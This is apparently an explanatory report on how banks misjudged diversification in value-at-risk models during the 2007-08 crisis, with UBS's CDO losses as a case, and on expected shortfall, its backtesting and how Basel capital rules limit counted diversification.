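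The five banks' VaRs moved closely together during the crisis, which fits the theory that VaR limits force banks to sell together. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute this to a common rise over many months, and doubt that such a slow change could cause the strong and immediate selling that the theory describes. A desk's own limit might still have forced it to sell within days if its model gave more weight to recent losses.

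### Diversification estimates before the crisis

Before June 2007, VaRs at the banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied were too high. They averaged roughly twice the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days, and losses almost never exceeded them. This is evidence that banks did not routinely exaggerate their diversification, which should have made their VaRs too low in ordinary times as well. The VaRs were high relative to the banks' daily results partly because those results included fees and interest, which are usually positive, while VaR covers only changes in the value of positions.

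Some researchers thought that banks might also be underestimating their diversification, which would make the total VaR too high. Perignon and Smith (2010), in *Diversification and Value-at-Risk*, tested this with the VaRs that large American banks disclosed for broad types of risk, such as shares, interest rates and currencies, and found no systematic underestimation. The banks' diversification benefits were "very close to (and quite often larger than)" those Perignon and Smith estimated from market data. They conclude that the separate VaRs for each type of risk must have been biased too.

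These findings suggest that two errors partly offset each other. A bank could overstate the risk of each business, somewhat overstate the benefit of diversification, and still report a total VaR that was too high. Nobody would have noticed the second error, because there were almost no exceptions to investigate.

*Do banks underestimate VaR diversification?* (Lin and Qin, 2007), a master's project that Perignon supervised, shows how such a test works. Lin and Qin used the square-root formula to combine each bank's separate VaRs for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. For the correlations, they used five market indices, one for each type of risk. They then compared the result with the total VaR that the bank had disclosed.

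The correlations between the indices were very low, averaging 0.037 for Canada and 0.01 for the United States. Some banks assumed less diversification than these figures implied. At Bank of Montreal, for example, the estimated total was on average 30% below the disclosed total. Other banks assumed more diversification, including Bank of America, whose disclosed totals from 2000 to 2004 were consistently below the estimates, which suggests that it was overestimating its diversification.

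Lin and Qin also report the average diversification benefit that each of six Canadian banks disclosed in the years up to 2006. The last column below adds how much each bank's VaR would rise if it ignored diversification between types of risk.

| Bank | Diversification benefit as a share of the separate VaRs | Rise in total VaR with no diversification |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce | 47% | 88% |
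| Royal Bank of Canada | 41% | 69% |
| Bank of Nova Scotia | 40% | 67% |
| Toronto-Dominion Bank | 36% | 56% |
| National Bank of Canada | 32% | 47% |
| Bank of Montreal | 20% | 26% |

Market indices are an imperfect guide to a bank's diversification because they can't show which of its businesses have bought and which have sold short.

A more serious limitation is that Perignon and Smith's data for the American banks run from late 2001 to early 2007, ending just before the crisis. They found that banks estimated diversification about right in those years, but diversification could still have fallen sharply a few months later. The finding does count against the idea that the banks had been using obviously unrealistic correlations all along.

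### Positions with almost no VaR at UBS

UBS had more exceptions in 2007 than any other bank in the first table, but its largest losses came from positions that were barely reflected in its VaR. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, puts UBS's write-downs in 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about $42.8bn. Most were on securities backed by American mortgages and other consumer debt.

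About half of the total, $21.7bn, came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts, such as mortgage bonds, and divides the claims on them into tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest, called super senior, loses money only after all the tranches below it have been used up. The super senior tranches were rated AAA, the top credit rating, and paid so little interest that outside investors didn't want them. UBS kept the super senior tranches of the CDOs it created and bought others, and before the crisis it held about $50bn of them.

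UBS treated these holdings as "VaR neutral", mainly because of their rating and the hedges it had bought. It had assumed their prices would behave like those of ordinary AAA corporate bonds, which rarely move much. The price of a super senior tranche also hardly changes while losses on the mortgages are small, but it can fall quickly once those losses have nearly used up the lower tranches.

A correct correlation would not have helped. If the rest of the bank has a VaR of V and the CDO desk has a VaR of zero, the square-root formula gives a firm-wide VaR of V at any correlation, because it multiplies the correlation by the CDO desk's VaR.

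The trading limits had the same flaw. Before the crisis, UBS repeatedly refused requests from its investment bank to raise them, but a position with no VaR uses up none of a VaR limit, however large it becomes. A cap on the face value of the holdings would have stopped their growth, but most of the business lines had no such cap. UBS also had no firm limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007.

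UBS's reports to senior managers also left out any position the bank considered fully hedged, even if the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS wrote down its $50bn of super senior CDOs by about 43%. At that rate, a $1bn holding with 3% protection would have lost the bank $400m after the hedge, yet the reports would not have included it.

Similar exposures had built up in separate parts of UBS. The unit that managed the bank's spare cash had invested in AAA-rated securities backed by mortgages, car loans and credit-card debt, which it expected to be able to sell within a month. The unit wrote down $1.99bn. Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge-fund business within UBS, accounted for about 22% of the total write-downs. In August 2007 the bank's exposure to the American mortgage market was 173.8bn Swiss francs long and 66.1bn short. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found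 that senior managers had no concise overview of the total.

UBS's stress tests were a second safeguard, but they relied on the same optimistic assumptions about AAA securities as its VaR. The regulator found no evidence that anyone had deliberately ignored the danger, but concluded that UBS had breached the Swiss requirement of proper business conduct.

UBS's own inquiry reached similar conclusions. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news report on the findings, describes the investment bank's reliance on VaR as inappropriate and says its mortgage teams were asking for higher risk limits in 2007 while UBS analysts were warning about subprime mortgages. But the analysts didn't foresee losses on AAA securities, so listening to them might not have been enough to prevent the bank's losses.

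Goldman Sachs had a more useful signal in December 2006, when its mortgage desk's losses exceeded the desk's VaR several days in a row. After investigating, the bank reduced its exposure, which Jorion credits with sparing it much of the pain of the following summer. A desk's own VaR doesn't take other desks into account, so a run of losses above it can reveal a problem that gains elsewhere would hide in the firm-wide figure. This works only if the model uses a realistic range of daily price movements for the desk's positions.

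### Correlation errors inside securities and hedges

Misjudged diversification contributed to UBS's CDO losses, but the mistake was about diversification among the borrowers behind the securities. A senior tranche is safe as long as some borrowers keep paying while others default, so it becomes risky if many default together. Jorion points out that the rating agencies had calibrated their models to a period of rising house prices and therefore underestimated how closely defaults were correlated.

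Suppose a pool contains a very large number of loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of them default. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 9,000 if the correlation between any two borrowers is 0.05, and about 1 in 23 if it is 0.3. The expected number of defaults is the same in both cases, so a bank could forecast the average default rate perfectly and still misjudge the tranche's chance of loss by a factor of nearly 400.

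A bank that accepted the AAA rating relied on this assumption without estimating any correlation itself. Its VaR model treated the tranche as a single safe bond, so the bank could have tested every correlation between its desks without finding the error.

Some hedges also relied on a hidden assumption about correlation. A trader could buy a company's bond together with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults. Jorion explains that most risk systems assigned both to the same risk factor, so in their calculations a gain on one always cancelled a loss on the other. In 2008 the gap between the two prices widened sharply, and traders who appeared to have little risk lost money.

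Even a small departure from a perfect hedge matters. If the bond and the swap each have a VaR of $10m, their joint VaR is zero at a correlation of −1 but $4.5m at a correlation of −0.9. A bank with many such trades could have a large exposure to the gap between bonds and swaps that did not appear in its VaR.

UBS also bought protection from specialist bond insurers. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission criticised the bank for ignoring that such an insurer becomes more likely to fail when the CDOs it has insured lose value. The hedge was therefore weakest when UBS was most likely to need it. A correlation between desks would not capture this dependence either, because it is between the loss on a security and the failure of its insurer.

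UBS was an extreme case of a wider problem. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of regulators from five countries, reviewed eleven large firms in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). It identified concentrated exposure to subprime securities as the main source of losses up to the end of 2007. Firms that did better had shared information across their businesses and changed the assumptions in their risk models as markets changed. According to Jorion's summary of the findings, the more successful firms had tested their correlations, while the firms with the heaviest losses had not.

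Many banks were slow to fix these weaknesses. In their second review, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the regulators in the Senior Supervisors Group found that fragmented computer systems still made it hard to identify and measure risks across a whole firm. They also judged the banks' assessments of their own progress too positive.

### An upper limit on the role of correlation

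Some of the losses would have occurred even with perfect models. The S&P 500 lost 38% in 2008, so a portfolio with half the market's sensitivity should have lost about 19%. Jorion uses this example to argue that a large loss may reflect bad luck and a deliberate choice to take risk. Measuring the effect of a misjudged correlation requires comparing the VaR a bank reported with the VaR it should have reported.

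Assuming that a bank had allowed for no diversification between types of risk gives a rough upper limit on the effect of misjudging it. At the six Canadian banks, this would have raised total VaR by 26% to 88%. During the crisis, average VaR at the three better American banks was 40% to 70% of the loss that they actually exceeded on 1% of days, so it would have had to be 1.4 to 2.5 times as high to match that loss. At the other two, average VaR was no more than 30% of that loss, so it would have had to be at least 3.3 times as high.

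If the American banks had diversification benefits similar to those in the Canadian table, correlation between types of risk could in principle explain the whole shortfall at the best of the five banks, but not at the two worst. Suppose one of those two reported a VaR of $30m when the correct figure was $100m. Removing the largest diversification benefit in the Canadian table would raise its VaR to only $56m, so the remaining $44m would have to come from other errors. Removing the whole benefit also assumes correlations of 1. Correlations seldom get close to that even in a crisis, so their actual contribution was probably much smaller.

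Correlation could have mattered more than this ceiling suggests, for two reasons. The ceiling covers only diversification between broad types of risk, while diversification within a type, such as between several share desks, is already part of the separate VaR for that type. The firm's VaR can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs when the distribution of losses is far from elliptical, as it is for CDO tranches.

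These qualifications hardly matter for UBS's write-downs because the ceiling is so low. At the end of 2006, UBS reported market-risk positions equivalent to 19.9bn francs of risk-weighted assets, for which regulators required 8% in capital, or about 1.6bn francs. That requirement came mostly from its VaR model. If diversification among UBS's businesses had been as great as among those in Jorion's earlier study, ignoring it would have raised the requirement to about 2.8bn francs. UBS wrote down more than ten times that amount over the next eighteen months.

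Although VaR covers days and the write-downs built up over many months, the gap between them is far too wide for any correlation between desks to explain. Almost all of UBS's write-downs on super senior CDOs must therefore have come from getting the risk of the CDOs themselves wrong, partly by misjudging the correlation between borrowers.

The evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate of what percentage of the excess of ordinary trading losses over VaR came from misjudged diversification. The diversification benefits in banks' annual reports can't be used to estimate it, because they come from the same models as the VaRs. At the end of 2007, a model using three years of data would have included only a few months of the crisis, so the reported benefit could have stayed much the same while the actual diversification disappeared. The reported benefit could also have changed only because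 the bank had changed its positions.

A proper answer would require each desk's positions and results for every day of the crisis. A researcher could then recalculate the firm's VaR twice, first with crisis correlations and pre-crisis volatilities, then with pre-crisis correlations and crisis volatilities, and count the exceptions that remained in each case. Outside researchers have had at best the daily totals for a few unnamed banks.

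Many of the losses of 2008 had little to do with the trading risks that VaR measures. The Senior Supervisors Group puts failures in managing liquidity at the centre of that year's crisis. Firms had bought assets that were hard to sell, using loans that they had to renew constantly, often overnight. Lenders then demanded much more collateral or stopped lending. A bank in that position may have to sell at a loss even if its estimates of volatility and correlation are correct.

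## Does expected shortfall make safer desk limits than value at risk?

Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss across a bank's worst outcomes, includes rare large losses that value at risk (VaR) can miss. The bank's total ES also never exceeds the sum of its desks' ES, so limits on each desk add up to a limit on the whole bank, which VaR doesn't guarantee.

For the worst share α of outcomes,

ES_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_u du

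Here VaR_u is the loss that the position should exceed with probability at most u. For 99% ES, α is 0.01, and the formula averages the VaRs at every confidence level from 99% to 100%. With 1,000 days of past results, a bank can estimate 99% ES by averaging the losses on the ten worst days.

The earlier example of two desks with rare losses, now with larger amounts, helps compare the two measures. Two independent positions each lose $100m with a probability of 0.9% and otherwise neither gain nor lose. The worst 1% of outcomes for one position consists of 0.9% with a loss of $100m and 0.1% with no loss, so its ES is $90m. When the bank holds both, at least one loses with a probability of 1.79%, and both lose with a probability of 0.0081%. The worst 1% of joint outcomes consists of 0.0081% with a loss of $200m and 0.9919% with a loss of $100m, so the joint ES is $100.8m.

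| Measure | Each position alone | Sum of the two | Both held, independent | Both held, always losing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $0 | $0 | $100m | $0 |
| 99% ES | $90m | $180m | $100.8m | $180m |

As before, the separate VaRs add up to less than the joint VaR if the positions are independent. The separate ES figures add up to $180m, which is enough in both cases.

The exact definition of expected shortfall matters when losses are discrete. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) warn against a similar measure that averages all outcomes at least as bad as the VaR. In the example, one position's VaR is zero and no day shows a gain, so this measure averages all days and gives only $0.9m. For the two positions together, it gives $100.5m. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions, such as the normal.

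ES is also less sensitive to the choice of confidence level. For one position, moving from 99% to 99.2% raises VaR from zero to $100m, but ES only from $90m to $100m.

### Why a bank can add up ES limits

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks:

risk(X + Y) ≤ risk(X) + risk(Y)

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) list subadditivity as one of four properties that a good risk measure should have, and call a measure with all four "coherent". The other three are that a position that can't lose money has no positive risk, that doubling a position doubles its risk, and that adding a fixed amount of cash lowers the risk by that amount. VaR lacks only subadditivity, while Acerbi and Tasche show that ES has all four properties.

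Expected shortfall (ES) is subadditive, meaning that a firm's ES is never larger than the sum of its desks' ES. In a record of 1,000 days, for example, the firm's 99% ES is its average loss over its ten worst days, which equals the sum of the desks' average losses on those same days. Each desk's average loss on those days can't exceed its own ES, which is its average loss over its own ten worst days.

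This guarantees that if the desk ES limits add up to no more than the firm-wide ES limit, and every desk stays within its own, the firm stays within its limit too. The guarantee holds for any correlation and any copula, even if they change overnight. It requires each desk's ES to be correct and all desks to use the same confidence level and period. It covers only the average of the worst outcomes, so the two positions in the example would fit within a firm-wide ES limit of $180m but could still lose $200m in a day.

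VaR limits don't guarantee this. Ten independent positions like those in the example would each have a VaR of zero, yet at least one would lose $100m on 8.6% of days. Smaller desk limits wouldn't help, because each position's VaR would be zero even if it could lose $1bn. A correlation of one is the worst case for ES, but a lower correlation can sometimes produce a higher VaR.

David Heath, one of Artzner's co-authors, wrote in the abstract of a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk* that VaR "does not allow risk limits to be allocated among activities in a firm". This claim is too strong for many trading desks, because the sum of the desk VaRs is still a valid ceiling on the firm's VaR when losses are roughly elliptical.

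Fat tails alone seldom make the joint VaR of two desks exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two independent desks have the same loss distribution, and the probability of a loss above x shrinks in proportion to x^(−a), so a smaller a means a fatter tail. Far into the tail, the two together are about twice as likely to lose more than x as one desk is. Their joint VaR is then about 2^(1/a) times a single desk's VaR, while adding the two VaRs gives a multiple of 2. At a = 3, a typical estimate for shares, the joint multiple is 1.26. It exceeds 2 only if a is below 1, but then the average loss is infinite and so is ES. In practice, joint VaR is most likely to exceed the sum for desks with rare, lumpy losses.

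*Proper Conditioning for Coherent VaR in Portfolio Management* argues that traders know more about their own markets than senior managers do, and that using this information may make VaR suitable for separate desk limits even when fat tails would otherwise make it fail. For example, a mixture of calm and turbulent days has fatter tails than either kind alone, so a trader who can tell them apart faces a distribution with thinner tails. However, this depends on traders having the right information, and in August 2007 they didn't know who else held their positions.

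### How much capacity the guarantee costs

To get the guarantee, a bank has to give up its allowance for diversification. With a firm-wide limit of $53m, each of the ten desks in the earlier example could have an ES limit of only $5.3m instead of $10m. If losses are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.2, the firm's ES would be about $28m with every desk at its limit, so nearly half of the firm-wide limit would go unused.

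The thirty simulated traders used only 31% of their division's limit on average, even before any such restriction. Their personal limits add up to €5.04m, so the bank would have to cut them by 41% to reduce the sum to €3m. Average use would then fall to about 19%, and average daily profit would fall from about €180,000 to €107,000.

A bank can't justify desk limits that add up to more than its firm-wide limit just by finding a better rule for adding up ES. When all desks' losses rise and fall together, the firm's ES equals the sum of the desks' ES, so desks using their full limits would breach the firm-wide limit. To set the larger limits, the bank would need a reason to rule out that case.

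The bank could instead limit each desk's contribution to the firm's ES, meaning the desk's average loss on the firm's worst days. These contributions add up exactly to the firm's ES. *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2002) lists this ease of decomposition as one advantage of ES over VaR. In the ten-desk example, a desk with an ES of $10m contributes $5.3m, so the bank could use its whole $53m limit.

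But a desk's contribution changes whenever another desk trades, so traders would need to know what the other desks were doing to apply their own limits. Also, if the bank estimates the contributions from days when the desks offset each other, they will be too low for a day when all the desks lose together.

An abstract by Artzner and his co-authors for the *9th Symposium on Finance, Banking, and Insurance* describes an internal market in which divisions compete for capital and risk limits. In principle, these would go to the divisions that could use them best. Straßberger's objections to such a market apply equally to expected shortfall and value at risk.

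### The same correlations produce the same error

A bank that finds the guarantee too restrictive will let its desk limits add up to more than the firm-wide limit, and will again rely on an estimate of correlation. Switching from VaR to ES hardly affects the result. For normally distributed losses, 97.5% ES, the level in the current Basel capital rules, is 2.34 standard deviations, and 99% VaR is 2.33.

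The square-root formula works the same way for ES as for VaR, because both are fixed multiples of the standard deviation. In the ten-desk example, a rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 would again put the firm 28% over its limit. In the crisis version, where a shared market factor became more volatile, the firm would still be 46% over after every desk had cut its positions.

Under the fatter-tailed t distribution with four degrees of freedom, 97.5% ES is 2.82 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.65. A bank that switched from VaR to ES but kept the same dollar limits would therefore have to hold positions about 6% smaller. That reduction is small compared with a 28% or 46% breach, and it disappears if the bank raises its limits to match the new measure.

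ES also doesn't correct for a sample that leaves out bad days. If the sample contains no sharp fall in AAA mortgage securities, a desk that holds them, as UBS's did, will have a low ES as well as a low VaR.

### How ES performs under market stress

Yamai and Yoshiba, two economists at the Bank of Japan, tested whether expected shortfall ranks risky portfolios correctly when extreme losses are large or tend to coincide. Their paper, *Comparative analyses of expected shortfall and value-at-risk under market stress*, starts with two portfolios that have the same expected payoff. Portfolio A loses 47.05 with a probability of 1%. Portfolio B loses 77.05 with a probability of 0.543% and 7.05 with a probability of 0.457%. Otherwise, neither loses more than 3.

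| 99% level | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 47.05 | 77.05 |
| VaR | 47.05 | 7.05 |
| ES | 47.05 | 45.05 |

Both measures rank B as safer, although its largest loss is much greater. VaR is badly misleading because it makes B look nearly seven times safer. ES puts the two close together, which is reasonable for a bank that cares about average losses on bad days. A bank that would fail if it lost 60 should clearly prefer A, but ES doesn't show this because it averages the losses.

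Yamai and Yoshiba then simulated pairs of assets a million times with each of the Gaussian, Gumbel and Frank copulas. They gave each pair the same overall rank correlation, so that the copulas differed mainly in how often extreme losses coincided. The Gumbel copula has tail dependence, which the Gaussian lacks, and the Frank has even weaker dependence in the tail than the Gaussian. A good measure should therefore give the highest risk for the Gumbel copula and the lowest for the Frank.

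At the 95% level, VaR could get this order wrong when the tail exponent a was 4 or lower. In one case it ranked the Gumbel pair as the safest of the three and the Frank pair as the riskiest. At the 99% level, VaR failed only when a was about 1.3, a tail so fat that the variance is infinite. ES, at every level tested, also failed only in that case. In this test, a bank that already uses 99% VaR would therefore gain less from ES than one that uses 95% VaR.

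Real exchange rates gave a similar result. Yamai and Yoshiba compared 18 emerging-market currencies with the yen, using daily data from November 1993 to October 2001. The emerging-market currencies generally had fatter tails, but 16 of them had a lower 95% VaR than the yen and ten had a lower 99% VaR. Six, including the Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, had a lower 99% ES. Yamai and Yoshiba count these cases as failures to detect fat tails. That may be too harsh a judgment of ES, since a currency with a fat tail but very small daily movements can still be less likely to cause a loss large enough to matter to a bank.

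They advise banks not to let either measure dominate risk management and to monitor fat tails and tail dependence directly. Even if the ranking is correct, the size of the estimate may be wrong. They knew the distribution in their simulations, but a bank has to estimate it.

### Trades that get around a limit

A limit gives traders a reason to look for risks that it doesn't capture. Yamai and Yoshiba describe an example by the economist Jón Daníelsson in which a trader buys an option that protects against moderate losses and sells one that protects someone else against losses just beyond the VaR. This lowers the desk's VaR but increases its largest losses. The trade is much less attractive under an ES limit, because the larger losses raise the average that ES measures.

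ES limits also have a loophole. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, argue that coherent measures such as ES can fail to curb risk-taking. For example, doubling a position doubles its ES, so if a position has an ES of zero or less, a trader can hold any amount of it without using up the limit.

Suppose a trade earns $100,000 on almost every day and loses $20m on one day in 10,000. The gains in the worst 2.5% of outcomes outweigh the rare loss, so those outcomes average a gain of about $20,000 and the expected shortfall (ES) is slightly negative. A trader could hold a thousand of these trades within any ES limit, and the bank would lose $20bn when the rare day came.

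If the probability were correct, the trade would be far too generous for anyone to offer in a competitive market. But a model that underestimates the probability of the loss can make a fairly priced trade look that generous. If the true chance of the loss is one in 1,000, one trade has an ES of $0.7m and a thousand have an ES of about $700m. Adding up the desk limits protects the bank from unknown dependence between desks, but not from an underestimated probability within a desk. A cap on position size would work even if the probability were wrong.

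### Estimating an average of rare losses

A bank has few extreme losses from which to estimate ES. A year of 250 trading days has only about six in the worst 2.5%. If those six losses average $10m, making the largest one $30m larger raises the ES estimate to $15m. The VaR estimate from the same record doesn't change, because it depends only on where the worst 2.5% begins.

Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. The table gives approximate standard errors for estimates from one year of independent daily results, as a percentage of the true value. These errors come from large-sample formulas, so they are only a rough guide at the 99% level, where a year contains two or three days with losses beyond VaR.

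| Measure | Normal losses | t distribution, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 10% | 19% |
| 99% ES | 11% | 30% |
| 97.5% ES | 9% | 20% |

When losses have fat tails, a bank would need about two and a half times as much data to estimate 99% ES as precisely as 99% VaR. Lowering the ES level to 97.5% removes nearly all of the difference, because the average then includes more days. Estimation error is therefore a much weaker objection to the 97.5% ES used in the capital rules than to 99% ES.

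A more serious problem is that ES depended much more than VaR on the choice of model in data from the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated ES from the daily trading results of five American banks, using several versions of their GARCH model. At the bank whose losses exceeded its own VaR on 10% of crisis days, average VaR differed by a factor of 1.8 across four versions of the model, and average ES by a factor of 3.3.

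The ES estimates were also too low for the large losses during the crisis. Before June 2007, a version of the model designed for extreme losses was roughly right, with losses beyond its VaR averaging between 1% and 19% more than the ES forecast for those days. During the crisis, they averaged between 20% and 83% more. Yet the average ES over all crisis days was higher than the average of those losses, because the estimates rose too much after each large loss and stayed too high on many days without one. The researchers calculated these estimates and did not use the banks' own ES figures, but a bank with the same history would have faced the same difficulty.

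### Can a bank check its ES?

Checking a VaR is easy because the bank only has to count exceptions. For several years, critics claimed that a bank couldn't test ES at all, citing the statistician Tilmann Gneiting's 2011 result that ES is not "elicitable". A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score to the correct forecast. Squared error works for an average. For 99% VaR, one such rule gives a penalty of 99 points for each dollar the loss is above the forecast and one point for each dollar it is below.

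A small example shows why no such score exists for ES. Suppose a desk has a 2% chance of losing $10m on one kind of day and a 0.5% chance of losing $20m on another. The 99% ES is $10m in both cases, so under any valid score, $10m would be the best forecast for each. If a day is equally likely to be of either kind, the expected score is the average of the two, so $10m is still the best forecast. But the correct ES is then $12.5m, because losses of $20m make up a quarter of the worst 1% of outcomes and losses of $10m make up the rest.

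Elicitability matters for ranking competing models, but a bank doesn't need it to check whether one model fits its results. In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014), Acerbi and Szekely introduced three tests of ES that don't assume a particular loss distribution. A bank can also rank ES models if it scores ES and VaR as a pair. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that the two are elicitable together.

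Regulators proposed a compromise in which banks would calculate capital with ES but test their models with VaR. The magazine column *Cutting edge* points out that this leaves the tail untested. A desk could have the right number of VaR exceptions while losing far more on each one than its ES implies.

A simple check for this error is to divide the loss on each exception day by that day's ES forecast. If the forecasts are right, the ratios should average one. With 97.5% ES and the fat-tailed t distribution above, the average over a year's six or so exceptions has a standard error of about 0.16. If a desk's extreme losses were 25% larger than its ES, the average would be only about one and a half standard errors too high, which could easily be chance. After four years the gap would be about three standard errors, enough to convince most risk managers if the desk's business and markets had not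 changed over that time.

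## How much diversification do capital rules let a bank count?

Capital rules set the minimum equity a bank must hold against its trading risk. The bank chooses its own trading limits, but the rules influence them because equity is expensive. A desk has to earn more to justify positions with a higher capital charge, and many banks give each desk a capital budget as well as a VaR limit. If the rules don't count the diversification between two desks, the bank needs more equity before both can use their limits in full, even if the desks offset each other in its own risk model.

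Capital rules influence a bank's trading limits only indirectly. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for derivatives dealers, notes in *European Commission Targeted Consultation on the Application of the Market Risk Prudential* (2026) that a bank may calculate its capital with a different model from the one it uses for daily risk management, as long as the two share their core design. A bank can therefore meet a strict capital rule and still assume full diversification when it sets desk limits. The extra equity would help it survive a breach of the firm-wide limit but wouldn't prevent one.

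### The stressed VaR of 2009

Before the financial crisis, banks with approved models based their capital on an ordinary VaR, which was low after several calm years. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a second, "stressed" VaR, which applies the price movements from twelve consecutive months of severe stress, such as 2007–08, to the bank's current positions. Both VaRs cover ten days at the 99% level. The charge is normally at least three times the average VaR of the past 60 trading days plus at least three times the average stressed VaR. If the two averages are $30m and $70m, adding the stressed VaR raises the minimum charge from $90m to $300m.

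A stressed VaR takes both its volatilities and its correlations from the same bad year instead of from calm periods. But banks could still count all the diversification that remained in that year, including diversification between shares, bonds and currencies if their supervisors accepted the method. Using a stressed year also doesn't help if the model uses the wrong prices for a position, as UBS's did for its super senior CDOs.

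### Half weight across risk classes

The current international standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, replaces both VaRs with 97.5% expected shortfall (ES). The bank searches market history back to at least 2007 for the twelve months that would be worst for its current portfolio.

Many of today's risk factors, such as particular interest rates or credit spreads, have no prices that old. The bank therefore calculates the stressed ES from a smaller set of factors with long histories, then scales it up:

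ES = ES(reduced set, stress) × max( ES(full set, now) / ES(reduced set, now), 1 )

Suppose the reduced set gives an ES of $40m in the stressed year and $20m in the latest year, while the full set gives $25m in the latest year. The stressed figure for the whole portfolio is then 40 × 25/20, or $50m.

The standard divides risk factors into five classes: interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. Within a class, the bank may use the correlations in its data. For diversification between classes, it has to calculate ES in two ways. The first calculation lets all the risk factors move together, as they did in the stressed year. The second moves one class at a time, holds the others constant, and adds up the five results. The charge gives each calculation half the weight:

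charge = 0.5 × ES(all classes together) + 0.5 × Σᵢ ES(class i alone)

If each of the five classes has an ES of 20 and the diversified total is 50, the charge is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75. The bank's model shows a diversification benefit of 50, and the rule lets the bank count 25. Under the square-root formula, increasing every correlation between classes from 0.06 to 0.45 would also raise the total from 50 to 75.

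The example starts from figures that already include the stress calibration and an adjustment for how long positions take to sell. Banks calculate ES over ten days and scale it up to a longer horizon for risk factors that the standard treats as harder to trade. That horizon is 20 days for shares in small companies, 40 for the credit spreads of investment-grade companies and 120 for the volatility of credit spreads. If every risk factor in a portfolio had a 40-day horizon, the portfolio's ES would be twice its ten-day ES.

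The example also leaves out the final steps. The bank multiplies its average charge over the past 60 days by 1.5, or by up to 2 if its VaR has had too many exceptions, and uses the latest charge instead if that is higher. It then adds separate charges for defaults and for risk factors with too few observed prices. If the 60-day average in the example is also 75, the multiplier alone raises the charge to 112.5, which is more than the sum of the five classes. But the multiplier has to cover every kind of model error, including volatility estimates that are too low.

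The half weight raises some banks' capital requirements much more than others'. A bank that trades only shares and has an ES of 50 must hold capital of 50 before the multiplier, while the bank with five risk classes and the same total ES must hold 75.

It also discourages hedges between classes. Suppose a bank holds only shares, with an ES of $20m, and buys government bonds with an ES of $10m as a hedge. If losses are normally distributed and the correlation is −0.3, the bank's total ES falls to $19.5m, but its charge rises from $20m to $24.7m. Even a perfect hedge, with a correlation of −1, would halve the bank's ES but leave its charge at $20m.

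A rule that gives such a hedge little credit has some justification, although the result looks perverse while the hedge works. Bonds and shares can switch from offsetting each other to falling together within days, as they did in April 2025. If the correlation between them rises from −0.3 to 0.3, the bank's ES becomes $24.9m, almost exactly the charge.

The rule offers much less protection against losses like those of August 2007. Two quantitative share strategies belong to the same risk class, so the bank may count whatever diversification between them it finds in its data. If the bank's worst twelve months began in September 2008, the stressed sample doesn't include August 2007. The standard horizon for shares in large companies is ten days, regardless of how many other funds hold them. A bank can, with its supervisor's approval, choose a longer horizon for a desk, but it would first have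 to recognise that the desk's positions are crowded.

### Low, medium and high correlations

Regulators also prescribe a standardised approach, in which they set the correlations. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* requires almost every bank to calculate this charge, including those that use their own models. Only banks with small or simple trading books may use an easier version. All banks must use the standardised approach for securitisations, so a bank whose own model showed almost no risk in holdings like UBS's CDOs could no longer hold almost no capital against them.

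The bank first measures how much each position would gain or lose from a small change in a risk factor, then multiplies the result by the weight prescribed for that factor. It combines these weighted amounts within each risk class using prescribed correlations and a version of the square-root formula. It then adds up the class totals with no allowance for diversification between classes.

Correlations can rise or fall under stress, so the bank does the calculation three times. The medium scenario uses the prescribed correlations. The high scenario multiplies them by 1.25, capped at 1. The low scenario replaces each correlation ρ with 0.75ρ or 2ρ − 1, whichever is larger. The bank's charge for these price risks is the largest of the three totals.

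Consider two positions with weighted amounts of 10 each and a prescribed correlation of 0.8.

| Positions | Low correlation (0.6) | Medium correlation (0.8) | High correlation (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both long | 17.9 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| One long, one short | 8.9 | 6.3 | 0 |

If a bank has bought two assets, a higher correlation is worse because they are more likely to fall together. If it has bought one and sold the other short, it relies on gains on one to offset losses on the other. A lower correlation makes that offset less reliable, so the capital charge rises as the correlation falls. A bank that tested only for rising correlations would conclude that a hedged book becomes safer in a crisis.

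A bank could lower its measured risk by assuming high correlations for portfolios that mix long and short positions and low correlations for portfolios that are only long. The Basel Committee therefore forbids this in its rules for default models.

The bank has to use one scenario for its whole portfolio. If the two pairs in the table belong to different risk classes, the bank's totals are 26.8 in the low scenario, 25.3 in the medium and 20.0 in the high, so the low scenario applies because its total is the largest. The long pair then contributes 17.9, although its own worst figure is 20.0. Taking the worst scenario for each pair separately would give 28.9. The three scenarios therefore don't cover a crisis in which correlations rise in one market and fall in another.

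The rules allow the following diversification:

| Rule | Within a risk class | Between risk classes |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed VaR (2009) | As in the stressed year | As in the stressed year, if the supervisor accepts the method |
| Expected shortfall (present standard) | As in the stressed year | Half of what the model shows |
| Standardised approach | Prescribed correlations, worst of three scenarios | None |

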